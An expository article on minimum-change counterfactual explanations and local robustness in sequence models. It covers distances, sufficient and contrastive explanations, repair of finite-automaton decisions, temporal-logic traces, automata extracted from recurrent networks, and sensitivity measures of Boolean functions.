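# Local robustness and minimum-change counterfactual explanations in sequence models

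## What a minimum-change explanation is and how it measures robustness

A minimum-change explanation explains a single decision by a model by giving the smallest edit to the input that would have changed that decision. It is one of several methods in explainable artificial intelligence, which aims to make the outputs of complex models understandable to people. The size of the edit also measures how robust the decision is, since no smaller edit would change it.

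Suppose a program labels film reviews by scoring each word. It scores "good", "warm", "funny" and "moving" at +1, "bad" and "dull" at −1, and every other word at 0, then outputs "positive" if the total is above zero and "negative" otherwise. The review "the acting is good" has a total of 1, so it is labeled positive. Replacing "good" with "bad" lowers the total to −1 and changes the label to negative. This program is a *classifier* because it assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes. "The acting is bad" is a *counterfactual* for the original review, meaning an altered input that the classifier puts in a different class. The number of words replaced, here one, is a *distance* between the two texts.

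Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, introduced counterfactual explanations as a way to give people reasons for automated decisions without disclosing how the model works. In their example, a lender rejects an applicant who earns £30,000 and explains that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The paper takes the idea of a "closest possible world" from philosophical work on counterfactual statements. It says the closest counterfactual is not always the most useful, since the smallest change may involve something the applicant cannot alter, and recommends offering several different ones.

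Researchers developed much of the theory for tables of features such as income and age. It also applies to *sequence models*, whose input is an ordered list of symbols or numbers (text, bytes, a time series). Positions in the sequence then take the place of features.

### The minimum change

Write f for the classifier, x for the input and d for the distance. The minimum change at x is the distance to the nearest counterfactual:

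r(x) = min { d(x, x′) : f(x′) ≠ f(x) }

If the classifier puts every input in the same class, no counterfactual exists and r(x) is infinite by convention. For "the acting is good", r(x) is 1. Several counterfactuals lie at that distance, and not all of them make sense. For example, "bad acting is good" has a total of 0, so the classifier also labels it "negative".

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) turns this quantity into a yes/no question named "minimum change required". Given a model, an input x and a whole number k, is there an input that differs from x in at most k places and gets a different output? The answer is yes exactly when r(x) ≤ k, so one can find r(x) by trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the answer is yes.

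### Why the same number measures robustness

The prediction for x is *locally robust* at distance k if no input within distance k of x falls in a different class. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, write this condition as f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ k. It holds exactly when r(x) > k.

- Suppose r(x) > k, and take any x′ within distance k of x. If x′ were in a different class, it would be a counterfactual closer than r(x), which is impossible because r(x) is the smallest such distance. So x′ is in the same class, and the prediction is robust at k.
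- Suppose the prediction is robust at k. Then every counterfactual lies further than k from x. That includes the nearest one, whose distance is r(x), so r(x) > k.

The review "a warm funny moving film" has a total of 3. Replacing one word lowers the total by at most 2, so it stays at 1 or more and the label stays positive. Replacing "warm" and "funny" with "bad" and "dull" lowers the total to −1 and flips the label. Hence r(x) = 2, and the prediction is robust at distance 1. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 49,995 ways to replace one word of this review, but the bound on the total covers them all, so none needs to be tested.

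Some recent methods directly use the equivalence. *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, a 2026 paper on image and tabular data, uses the same search to show what would correct a wrong classification and how close a correct one is to becoming wrong.

However, r(x) is a worst-case measure. It shows whether any change of a given size can flip the output, but not how often ordinary noise will. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) argues that the distance to the nearest counterfactual is therefore a poor guide to robustness in real use. Two inputs can be equally far from the boundary between classes, but if the boundary curves around one and away from the other, random noise will push the first across it more often.

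### Upper and lower bounds

Establishing r(x) exactly requires ruling out every counterfactual at a smaller distance, which is often computationally hard. It is usually easier to find upper and lower bounds. Any counterfactual x′ found by a search gives the upper bound r(x) ≤ d(x, x′). For a lower bound, one needs a *certificate*, a proof that the prediction is constant within distance k, which implies that r(x) > k.

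Izza and Marques-Silva give a small example that shows both an upper and a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. They trained a classifier on five labelled numbers, and it outputs class 1 from about 0.6946 upwards and class 0 below that. The input 0.7 is in class 1. The nearest training number in class 0 is 0.4, so the distance from 0.7 to the boundary is at most 0.3. The number 0.6 is also in class 0, which lowers the upper bound to 0.1. Every number between 0.695 and 0.705 is in class 1, so 0.005 is a lower bound. The true distance is about 0.0054.

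In practice, people risk mistaking an upper bound on a model's robustness for a guarantee. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) points out that researchers usually measure vulnerability by running search algorithms against a model. These algorithms are not optimal, so they tend to overestimate the change that the model can withstand. CLEVER is a score meant to estimate a lower bound instead, based on how steeply the model's output changes at randomly sampled points. The paper shows that the score can be too high when those slopes are misleading, so it does not guarantee that the model can withstand a change of the estimated size.

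Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues describe the usual way to tighten both bounds together, a binary search over distances, in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026). At each step, a verifier either proves that no counterfactual lies within the chosen distance, which raises the lower bound, or finds one, which lowers the upper bound. They ran the search on 1,000 images of handwritten digits until the bounds were within 0.001 of each other. A standard verifier finished 160 images within the time limit and their faster version finished 185, so even the faster version failed to reach that precision on r(x) for more than four-fifths of the images.

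### Distances

The value of r(x) depends on the distance d. Five distances are common for sequences. Every example except the one for the Levenshtein distance uses the sequences (3, 5, 2) and (3, 1, 5), whose entries differ by 0, 4 and 3.

| Distance | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming | number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ | 2 |
| Levenshtein | fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other | "stale" to "tales": 2 |
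| l1 (Manhattan) | sum of the absolute differences | 0 + 4 + 3 = 7 |
| l2 (Euclidean) | square root of the sum of the squared differences | √(0 + 16 + 9) = 5 |
| l∞ (Chebyshev) | largest absolute difference | 4 |

"Stale" becomes "tales" with two edits, deleting the first letter and adding an "s" at the end, but the Hamming distance between the words is 5 because no position matches. Distances for numbers also allow different edits. An l∞ distance of 1 allows every reading in a time series to change by up to 1, while a Hamming distance of 1 allows a single reading to take any value.

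The choice of distance can greatly change the counterfactual, even when the network stays the same. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades and asked what change to a student's features would bring the prediction to the average. One student had a grade-point average of 3.1 and an entrance-exam score of 39. Under the plain squared Euclidean distance, the counterfactual had a grade-point average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. Under an l1 distance that divides each difference by the typical spread of that feature, the grade-point average stayed at 3.1 and the exam score fell to 34. For another student, the squared Euclidean distance led to a grade-point average of 8.4, far outside the normal range.

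Whether a nearest counterfactual exists also depends on the type of input. For text and bytes, Hamming and Levenshtein distances are whole numbers, and any non-empty set of these has a smallest member. So if there is any counterfactual, one lies at exactly r(x). Real-valued inputs may have no nearest counterfactual. In the one-number classifier of Izza and Marques-Silva, the boundary value belongs to class 1. Starting from 0.7, the numbers just below the boundary are counterfactuals, but none is nearest because their distances approach 0.0054 without reaching it. Starting from 0.4, in class 0, the nearest counterfactual is the boundary value, at a distance of about 0.2946.

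For this reason, Elsaleh and colleagues define the robustness radius as an infimum, the largest number that no counterfactual's distance falls below. If no counterfactual is at distance exactly r(x), the prediction is robust at r(x) as well as at every smaller distance.

### Any other class, or a chosen one

The definition of r(x) counts a move to any other class, but people who ask for an explanation often have a particular class in mind. Suppose the review program had three labels: positive above zero, neutral at zero and negative below. "A warm funny film" has a total of 2. Replacing "warm" with "dull" makes it neutral, but making it negative takes two replacements. If r_c(x) is the minimum change that leads to class c, then r(x) is the smallest r_c(x) over all classes other than the current one. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) applies the same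 rule to certificates, taking the smallest of the bounds for the individual classes.

A certificate against every other class therefore holds for the chosen class too. A counterfactual in the chosen class gives an upper bound on r(x), possibly a loose one. The method of Wachter and colleagues is of the chosen-class kind. It looks for an x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output, f(x′) is here a numerical score, and the weight λ grows until the output is close enough to y′. Such a search can settle on a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood, so they started it from several random points and kept the best result. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, likewise define the counterfactual by a chosen output. With only two classes, as in the work of Barceló and colleagues,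 the distinction disappears.

### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

A counterfactual shows what to change, but an explanation can also list what is enough to keep the prediction the same. A *sufficient reason*, or abductive explanation, is a set of positions whose values guarantee the prediction whatever the other positions contain. A *contrastive explanation* is a set of positions where changes can alter the prediction while the rest stay fixed. In both cases, no position can be dropped from the set.

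Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) that sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations determine each other. Every sufficient reason is a minimal set that shares at least one position with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. They derived this from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of fault diagnosis. The core of the argument is that a set S of fixed positions fails to guarantee the prediction exactly when some counterfactual changes no position in S. In that case, some contrastive explanation lies outside S. So S guarantees the prediction exactly when it shares a position with every contrastive explanation. The same reasoning works with the two kinds of explanation swapped.

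The result holds only when a switch to any other class counts as a change, not when the switch must be to a chosen class. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) applies the result to the positions of a string and treats all other outcomes as one class for the same reason.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) analyzes a function of three features that outputs 1 if (x1 and x2) or x3 is true, and 0 otherwise. At the input (1,0,0) the output is 0.

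- Changing x2 alone gives (1,1,0), with output 1. Changing x3 alone gives (1,0,1), also with output 1. Changing x1 alone gives (0,0,0), and the output stays 0. The contrastive explanations are {2} and {3}.
- With x2 and x3 fixed at 0, the output is 0 whatever x1 is. With only one of them fixed, the other features can still bring the output to 1. The only sufficient reason is {2,3}.

The set {2,3} shares an element with both {2} and {3}, and removing either element leaves a set that overlaps only one of them. Conversely, the minimal sets that share an element with {2,3} are {2} and {3}.

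At (1,1,1), where the output is 1, the sufficient reasons are {3} and {1,2}, and the contrastive explanations are {1,3} and {2,3}. The smallest change that flips the output therefore has two positions. This minimum also follows from the duality, because any set of changes that flips the output must include a position from each sufficient reason, and {3} and {1,2} have no position in common.

Under Hamming distance, the smallest contrastive explanation has exactly r(x) members. Let D be the set of r(x) positions at which a nearest counterfactual differs from x. Freeing D allows the prediction to change, so D contains a contrastive explanation, which has at most r(x) members. Conversely, freeing the positions in any contrastive explanation yields a counterfactual that differs from x only there, so every contrastive explanation has at least r(x) members. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations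 of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, use this to compute robustness for random forests, which classify by a vote among decision trees. They define the robustness of a decision as the smallest number of features that must change to flip it, and obtain it as the length of the shortest "necessary reason", their name for a contrastive explanation.

A contrastive explanation can be larger than the smallest one even when no position can be dropped from it. For example, the three-feature function has two contrastive explanations at (0,0,0), {3} and {1,2}. A program that tries to drop positions one at a time may end with {1,2}, which proves only that r(x) ≤ 2, although r(x) = 1.

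Even so, such programs give fairly tight upper bounds. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva compared their method with three popular counterfactual methods on 3,755 predictions by tree ensembles. Their sets had about 2.0 features on average, while the counterfactuals changed 2.3 features with DiCE, 3.5 with Growing Spheres and 20.6 with the Wachter method. The Wachter figure is high partly because that method minimises a different distance, not the number of changed features.

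Very small contrastive explanations can expose what a model relies on. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues examined a classifier that separates real images of handwritten digits from computer-generated fakes. For one real digit, changing any one of many pixels near the edge flipped the label, so r(x) = 1 and the prediction is fragile. The position of these pixels shows that the classifier had picked up on a defect in the generator, which tends to leave a few grey pixels near the edge that real images seldom have.

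### Robustness of the prediction and of the explanation

Researchers use "robustness" for two properties. The first is the robustness of the prediction at x, which r(x) measures. The second is the robustness of the explanation, meaning whether the counterfactual stays much the same, or stays valid, when something else changes. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) explicitly sets the first aside and measures the second as the expected distance between the counterfactuals for an input and for a slightly perturbed version of it. Other researchers study whether a counterfactual stays valid after the model changes, and *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) finds that counterfactuals with this kind of robustness are generally farther from the original input.

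In the one-number classifier, a prediction can be robust even when its counterfactual explanation is not. The prediction at 0.4 is robust up to a distance of about 0.29, and its nearest counterfactual is the boundary value, about 0.6946. If retraining moves the boundary to 0.70, that value falls into class 0 and the explanation is wrong, although the prediction at 0.4 is slightly more robust than before.

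## Finite automata: the minimum change computed exactly

A deterministic finite automaton is the simplest kind of sequence model, and its minimum change is easy to compute exactly. Programmers use automata to search text for patterns, split source code into tokens and scan network traffic for known attacks. An automaton has a finite set of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input letter. It begins in a start state and reads a word one letter at a time, using the table to find each next state. It assigns the word to one of two classes, "accept" if it finishes in an accepting state and "reject" otherwise.

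Cuartas Granada and colleagues work through an automaton over the letters a to z that accepts four patterns:

- abc, then one or more d's
- ab, then any letter from c to z, then one or more e's
- b, then one or more c's, then da
- b, then one or more c's

The automaton rejects the word accc, which fits none of these. It accepts 27 words of the same length: bccc, bcda, abcd and the 24 words that consist of ab, then a letter from c to z, then e. The closest to accc is bccc, which differs only in the first letter, so r(accc) = 1 under Hamming distance.

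### Computing the distance letter by letter

Listing the accepted words is impractical for long inputs because their number can grow exponentially with length. A faster method uses the fact that an automaton's only memory is its current state. If two altered beginnings of a word lead to the same state, every continuation has the same outcome for both, so the method can keep only the one with fewer changes.

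Let w be a word of n letters, w_i its i-th letter, and δ(p, c) the state that follows state p on letter c. Let D(i, q) be the fewest substitutions in the first i letters that bring the automaton to state q. At the beginning, D(0, q) is 0 for the start state and infinite for every other state. After that,

D(i, q) = min { D(i−1, p) + [c ≠ w_i] : δ(p, c) = q }

where the square bracket is 1 if c differs from w_i and 0 if they are the same. The minimum runs over every state p and letter c that lead to q. If the automaton rejects w, then r(w) is the smallest D(n, q) among the accepting states. If it accepts w, r(w) is the smallest among the other states. This is an example of dynamic programming, which solves a problem by storing the answers to smaller versions of it.

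The table below applies the recurrence to accc. Each label is a word that leads to its state at the lowest cost. No continuation from the "dead" state leads to acceptance.

| Letters read | Fewest changes that reach each state |
|---|---|
| a | "a" 0, "b" 1, dead 1 |
| ac | dead 0, "ab" 1, "bc" 1 |
| acc | dead 0, "abc" 1, "bcc" 1, "abd" 2, "bcd" 2 |
| accc | dead 0, "bccc" 1, "abcd" 2, "abce" 2, "bccd" 2, "bcda" 3 |

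In the last row, every state except the dead one and "bccd" is accepting. The smallest value among the accepting states is 1, for bccc. A program that also stores the p and c that gave each minimum can trace these choices backwards to recover the counterfactual.

For an automaton with m states, an alphabet of |Σ| letters and an input of length n, the computation takes about |Σ| × m × n steps, so doubling the input length doubles the work. An automaton for the four patterns needs 12 states, so accc takes about 26 × 12 × 4 = 1,248 steps. Trying every four-letter word would mean checking 456,976 words.

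### Insertions and deletions

To allow insertions and deletions as well, one can treat the problem as finding the shortest path through a graph. Each node (i, q) means that the first i letters of w are dealt with and the automaton is in state q. There are four kinds of step:

- Keeping the next letter leads from (i−1, p) to (i, δ(p, w_i)) and costs 0.
- Replacing it with c leads from (i−1, p) to (i, δ(p, c)) and costs 1.
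- Deleting it leads from (i−1, p) to (i, p) and costs 1.
- Inserting c leads from (i, p) to (i, δ(p, c)) and costs 1.

The Levenshtein version of r(w) is the length of the shortest path from the start to a node (n, q) whose state q belongs to the opposite class. Insertions leave i unchanged and can form cycles, so a single pass in a fixed order may miss the shortest path. Dijkstra's algorithm avoids this by always continuing from the unfinished node with the smallest known distance from the start.

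The two distances can differ. The automaton above rejects abbcd, and deleting one b gives the accepted word abcd, so the Levenshtein distance is 1. With substitutions alone, the nearest accepted word is abcdd, two changes away.

The method is much older than explainable AI. Wagner (1974), in *Order-n correction for regular languages*, proposed it for correcting errors such as misspellings, in time proportional to the length of the input. Allauzen and Mohri (2009), in *Linear-Space Computation of the Edit-Distance between a String and a Finite Automaton*, reduced the memory required. Since every step either stays at the same i or moves to the next, a program can discard the distances for earlier letters. They apply the method to problems such as comparing a protein with a family of related proteins. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) describes the same calculation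 as an intersection of two automata, one that gives every string its distance from w and one that accepts only the target language.

### Finding one explanation

The repair bccc shows that changing the first letter can reverse the rejection. But the first letter is not a sufficient reason, one that guarantees the rejection by itself, because the automaton accepts abcd.

To find one, Cuartas Granada and colleagues start with every position fixed and try to free them one at a time. A position becomes free if the automaton still rejects every word that matches the remaining fixed letters. Working from left to right on accc, with a question mark for each free position:

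- Freeing position 1 gives ?ccc. The accepted word bccc matches this, so position 1 stays fixed.
- Freeing position 2 gives a?cc. No accepted word matches, so position 2 becomes free.
- Freeing position 3 gives a??c. Every accepted four-letter word that begins with a ends in d or e, so position 3 becomes free too.
- Freeing position 4 gives a???. The accepted word abcd matches, so position 4 stays fixed.

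The result is the sufficient reason {1,4}. Working from right to left gives {1,2} instead, because no accepted word begins with ac. Each of the n checks takes about |Σ| × m × n steps, so the total is of order |Σ| × m × n².

The procedure for a contrastive explanation works in reverse. It starts with every position free and fixes each letter if some accepted word still matches. Going from left to right, it returns {2,4}, which gives the repair abcd. The only other contrastive explanation is {1}. The dynamic program finds this one-letter repair directly and takes a factor of n fewer steps, so it is better if only the smallest change is needed, but it does not provide a sufficient reason.

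### Finding every explanation

A single explanation depends on the order of the checks, so Cuartas Granada and colleagues also list all of them. They use the duality between the two kinds of explanation, by which every contrastive explanation shares a position with every sufficient reason. Their algorithm repeatedly proposes a smallest-possible set that overlaps all the sufficient reasons found so far. For accc, it runs as follows:

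1. With no sufficient reasons found yet, the first proposal is the empty set. Changing nothing leaves accc, which the automaton rejects, so the procedure above extracts a sufficient reason, {1,4}.
2. The next proposal must contain 1 or 4. Freeing position 1 allows bccc, so {1} is a contrastive explanation.
3. The next proposal is {4}. No accepted word matches acc?, so the other three positions must contain a sufficient reason. The procedure extracts {1,2}.
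4. A new proposal must now overlap both {1,4} and {1,2} without containing position 1. The only option is {2,4}, which allows abcd and is therefore a contrastive explanation.
5. No proposals remain, so both lists are complete.

One can score each position by the share of sufficient reasons in the full list that contain it. Position 1 scores 1, positions 2 and 4 score 0.5, and position 3 scores 0. The minimum change does not show that positions 2 and 4 matter.

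The lists can be very long. Suppose an automaton accepts a 26-letter word if it has ab in the first two positions, or cd in the next two, and so on up to yz in the last two. It rejects the alphabet in capital letters. This rejection has 13 contrastive explanations, one for each pair of positions. A sufficient reason must fix one position in each pair to prevent all 13 changes, so there are 2¹³ = 8,192 sufficient reasons.

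### Why regular expressions are harder

People usually write patterns as regular expressions, such as bc+ for "b, then one or more c's". Every regular expression has an equivalent deterministic automaton, but the automaton can be exponentially larger. For example, a short expression can require the 20th letter from the end of a string of a's and b's to be an a. The automaton must track the last 20 letters, which takes at least 2²⁰ states (about a million), even though the explanation for any decision is a single position.

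Cuartas Granada and colleagues prove that finding even one sufficient reason from a regular expression is PSPACE-hard if each free position may hold any string, including the empty one. This makes it at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and most researchers believe the hardest of these take more than polynomial time. The proof starts with a word that the expression matches. If the expression matches every string, the only sufficient reason is the empty set, because nothing needs to stay fixed. Otherwise, the empty set is not a sufficient reason. Finding a sufficient reason therefore also determines whether the expression matches every string, which is a PSPACE-complete problem.

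The minimum change is harder to compute for accepted words than for rejected ones. A regular expression converts easily into a small *nondeterministic* automaton, which can have several possible next states and accepts a word if any path ends in an accepting state. Repairing a rejected word therefore only requires finding one accepting path that needs the least change to the word. Allauzen and Mohri note that, for automata built from regular expressions in a standard way, this takes time proportional to the length of the word times the size of the automaton. Flipping an accepted word requires finding a word for which no path ends in an accepting state.

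### How the enumeration performs

Cuartas Granada and colleagues tested how quickly they could list every explanation, with a limit of 600 seconds for each run. They used four sets of problems:

| Problems | Automata | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Packet inspection | one nondeterministic automaton for 98 traffic signatures, with 30,590 states and 2,752,238 transitions | 4 to 2,557 letters, 156 on average |
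| DNA | automata for known motifs (short recurring patterns) | 810 real sequences of 62 to 2,000 letters |
| Random patterns | 64 automata that search for randomly chosen short words | 10 accepted and 10 rejected words per automaton, 100 to 1,000 letters long |
| Mazes | 861 mazes from 10×10 to 50×50 cells, each as an automaton that accepts successful paths | failed paths, made by putting one to five random changes into a correct path |

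Their software could not convert the packet-inspection automaton into a deterministic one, but the enumeration still scaled to it. Testing first which single-letter changes flip the result helped greatly. This step also helped with DNA but not with mazes.

On average, a word had 50 sufficient reasons with 11 positions each and 255 contrastive explanations with 15 positions each. About eight of the contrastive explanations had a single position, and the paper notes that one change is often enough to flip the decision. Runs that finished took 19 to 24 seconds on average, depending on the version of the algorithm.

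About 1,000 maze problems reached the time limit. Many runs on rejected words in the random-pattern set were also long, because a long text that lacks a short pattern has many separate places where a few changes would create the pattern, and a sufficient reason has to block them all. In the runs that timed out, the versions that search for sufficient reasons first had found about 52,000 sufficient reasons on average, compared with 540 contrastive explanations. The experiments measured only speed, not whether people find the explanations useful.

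### A large distance with a short reason

Suppose an automaton accepts only the word of n b's, and the input is n a's. Every letter has to change, so r(w) = n, the largest possible Hamming distance between words of that length. Yet any single a guarantees rejection. There are n sufficient reasons with one position each, and one contrastive explanation with all n positions.

The opposite happens when the input is n b's. Changing any letter leads to rejection, so r(w) = 1, but the only sufficient reason for acceptance contains all n positions. The distance therefore doesn't indicate how short the reason for a decision is.

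Cuartas Granada and colleagues prove a similar result for an automaton that accepts any input containing n a's in a row, when the input is 2n b's. If n = 5, it takes five changes to create a run of five a's. But no such run can occur while the b's at positions 5 and 10 remain. However large n is, two positions are enough to guarantee rejection. They argue that the edit distance alone can be misleading. It correctly measures robustness, but it is an inadequate explanation because a long list of changes does not isolate the few letters that already rule out acceptance.

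### How insertions change the explanations

The explanations also depend on what a free position may contain. The four-pattern automaton rejects ceccd. If each free position must hold a single letter, the e in position 2 is a sufficient reason, because no accepted five-letter word has e as its second letter. But if a free position may hold any non-empty string, replacing the first c with ab and each of the last three letters with e gives abeeee, which the automaton accepts. The e alone is then no longer sufficient, but fixing positions 2 and 3 is, because no accepted word contains "ec".

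Allowing more kinds of edit generally makes a result easier to change, and so harder to guarantee. Every sufficient reason under the wider set of edits contains a sufficient reason under the narrower set, and every contrastive explanation under the narrower set contains a contrastive explanation under the wider set.

One of the mazes shows the effect on repairs. The failed path has 13 moves, and its final move to the right is a sufficient reason for failure among paths of that length. If each move can only be replaced by one other move, the smallest contrastive explanation is {8,11,13}. If a free position may hold several moves, {13} is enough, since the path can continue from there to the exit. The path may still be more than one edit away from success, because a contrastive explanation counts only the positions that change, while Levenshtein distance also counts every extra move.

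### Rules about events over time

An ordinary automaton reads one letter per step, but records of real processes often contain several events at the same moment. Such a record, called a trace, lists the events at each time step. *Linear temporal logic over finite traces* is a language for writing rules about traces, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "next".

*Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) defines sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations for these rules. Its explanations use each event at each time step, with the value "happened" or "did not happen", in place of positions in a word.

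Their example is a delivery robot with two rules. Every request must eventually lead to a delivery, and charging must immediately follow every low-battery signal. In a two-step trace, the robot receives a request at step 1, then another request and a low-battery signal at step 2, but it never delivers or charges. The low-battery signal at step 2 is a sufficient reason for the violation, because the trace ends before charging could follow.

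One contrastive explanation adds a delivery at step 1 and removes both the request and the signal at step 2. This repair needs all three changes, but the minimum change is 2, because adding a delivery at step 2 instead would serve both requests and leave only the signal to remove.

Fionda and colleagues prove the same duality that holds for automata, but the computation is harder. Checking whether a set of events guarantees the outcome is coNP-complete, and checking whether changes to the set can reverse the outcome is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case of either problem in polynomial time. With a deterministic automaton, both checks take polynomial time, but a short formula can correspond to a very large automaton.

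They tested their program on 3,422 problems from six real event logs, five about travel expenses and one about hospital patients with sepsis. Software learned the rules from the logs. With 10 seconds of processor time per problem, the program found every explanation in 1,053 cases, about 31%. It usually found a first sufficient reason within a tenth of a second, but in 155 of the unfinished cases it found no contrastive explanation.

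In the finished cases, the median sufficient reason had 4 to 6 items, depending on the log, and the median contrastive explanation had 12 to 20. So short reasons occur alongside long repairs in real data as well as in constructed examples, though a trace with a long repair may also have a shorter one.

The program also performed better than caupybara, an earlier tool that tries sets of changes in order of size. The test used a formula with N broken rules, each with two possible fixes, which gives 2ᴺ repairs of N changes each. Caupybara found no repairs within 10 seconds when N was above 4. The new program listed all 4,096 repairs for N = 12.

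### Sequences of numbers

Finite automata need a finite alphabet, so they cannot directly compare arbitrary numbers. *Register automata* can, because they store a few past values and compare new ones with them. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compute robustness for these automata in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, again by finding a shortest path. The running time is polynomial for a fixed number of registers but grows exponentially with that number. The search covers counterfactuals of any length. A nearest one may not exist for real-valued inputs, so the method returns one whose distance is as close to the minimum as the user requires.

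One of their automata identifies a rising market by successively higher peaks and troughs. It classifies S&P 500 share prices from both February and June 2024 as rising. A small drop in the last price of the month would not change the classification for February, but even a slight drop could change it for June.

### Automata extracted from neural networks

A *recurrent neural network* also reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a state, but its state is a list of numbers with a vast range of possible values. If an automaton behaved the same way as the network, one could use it to compute the network's minimum change.

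*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) builds such an automaton by starting with a separate state for each input sequence and merging those that the network represents identically. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, instead group similar internal states into clusters and keep the most frequent transitions between them. They tested this on seven simple languages of 0s and 1s. For one type of network, the extracted automaton was correct in 50% to 100% of attempts, depending on the language, and 75% on average.

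An automaton extracted from an accurate network does not always match the network. In one test, Wang and colleagues trained networks on data with four wrong labels. One network classified 99% of the test strings correctly, but its extracted automaton agreed with the network on only 40% of them. Agreement improved with more clusters.

Even close agreement on ordinary test strings is weak evidence of robustness. In one of the languages, an even number of consecutive 0s must follow every odd run of 1s. An automaton extracted from an Elman network, a simple type of recurrent network, agreed with the network on nearly all the test strings for this language. An Elman network was then tested on strings of 200 symbols, much longer than those in its training, using only single-symbol edits that should leave the correct label unchanged. Only about 4% of the accepted strings kept their label under all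 the edits tested. For the other networks and languages in this test, the figure was at least 96%.

An extracted automaton is still useful for finding counterfactuals, because running the network on a proposed counterfactual shows whether it is valid. If the output changes, the counterfactual's distance from the original is an upper bound on the network's r(x). If not, the automaton is wrong about that string or the original. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar method to find inputs on which a network breaks a given rule. It checks each suspected violation on the network and uses false alarms to correct the automaton before searching again.

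A lower bound for the automaton does not necessarily hold for the network. Even if no edit within distance k changes the automaton's decision, the network may classify one of the edited strings differently. Khmelnitsky et al. and Hong et al. both check agreement between the two on random samples, which gives a statistical guarantee over a chosen distribution of inputs but little information about the neighbors of one particular input. For example, a string of 200 binary symbols has only 200 neighbors at Hamming distance 1, out of 2²⁰⁰ strings of the same length, so a uniform random sample will almost certainly miss them all.

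No algorithm can check the agreement exactly for every recurrent network. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) proves that equivalence between a probabilistic automaton and a general recurrent language model is undecidable, so no algorithm can compute a distance between the two models in every case. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dantsin and Wolpert, 2024) proves that robustness itself is undecidable for recurrent networks, including robustness to insertions and deletions.

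Dantsin and Wolpert allow networks unlimited memory and running time, and define robustness over all inputs at once. If a network always produces an answer and the alphabet is finite, we can still determine whether r(w) > k for a single word w by testing every word within distance k. A 200-letter word over 26 letters has 5,000 words at Hamming distance 1 and about 12 million at distance 2.

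## Parity, majority and transformers: how many single changes flip the output

The minimum change r(x) gives the distance to the nearest counterfactual, but not how many counterfactuals lie at that distance. For example, r(x) is 1 whether just one of the possible single edits flips the decision or all of them do. Three measures from the theory of Boolean functions distinguish these cases. A Boolean function maps a string of 0s and 1s to a single 0 or 1.

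- The *sensitivity* s(x) is the number of positions at which flipping that one bit changes the output.
- The *block sensitivity* bs(x) is the largest number of non-overlapping sets of positions such that flipping all the bits in any one set changes the output.
- The *certificate size* C(x) is the number of positions in the smallest sufficient reason. Complexity theorists call any set of positions that guarantees the output a certificate. This is a different meaning from a proof of robustness within some distance.

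Parity and majority on five bits show how the measures differ. Parity outputs 1 if the number of 1s is even, and majority outputs 1 if there are more 1s than 0s.

| Function and input | Minimum change | Sensitivity | Block sensitivity | Certificate size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, any input | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Majority, 11111 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Majority, 11100 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

For parity on five bits, every single flip changes the output, so a sufficient reason has to fix all five. For majority at 11111, at least three bits must change to flip the output. Five positions can't hold two disjoint sets of three, so the block sensitivity is 1, and fixing any three of the 1s guarantees the output. At 11100, flipping any of the three 1s changes the output, but flipping a 0 only enlarges the majority, so the only sufficient reason consists of the three 1s.

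For binary inputs, r(x) = 1 exactly when s(x) is at least 1, and s(x) is then the number of nearest counterfactuals. A minimum-change explanation of a parity decision on a five-bit input therefore gives only one of five equally close counterfactuals, and does not show that the other four bits matter just as much.

Block sensitivity can be much larger than sensitivity. Virza (2010), in *Sensitivity versus block sensitivity of Boolean functions*, constructs a family of functions that shows this. One small member takes nine bits in three groups of three and outputs 1 if at least one group is 110 or 001. When all nine bits are 0, only the last bit of each group can flip the output by itself, so the sensitivity is 3. Flipping the first two bits of a group together also flips the output, which brings the block sensitivity to 6. In larger members of the family, the block sensitivity is about half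 the square of the sensitivity.

### Two inequalities

Every sufficient reason shares at least one position with every contrastive explanation. This duality gives a lower bound on certificate size and another on the minimum change.

Take bs(x) non-overlapping sets that each flip the output. Each set contains a contrastive explanation, so the smallest sufficient reason must include a position from every set. These positions are all different because the sets do not overlap. Hence C(x) ≥ bs(x). Single flips are themselves non-overlapping sets, so the full chain is

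s(x) ≤ bs(x) ≤ C(x)

*Block Sensitivity and Certificate Complexity of Rotation Symmetric Boolean Functions* (2026) uses this chain to find block sensitivity without searching for the sets. When s(x) and C(x) are equal, bs(x) must have the same value. This gives the block sensitivity of parity and of majority on the input 11100.
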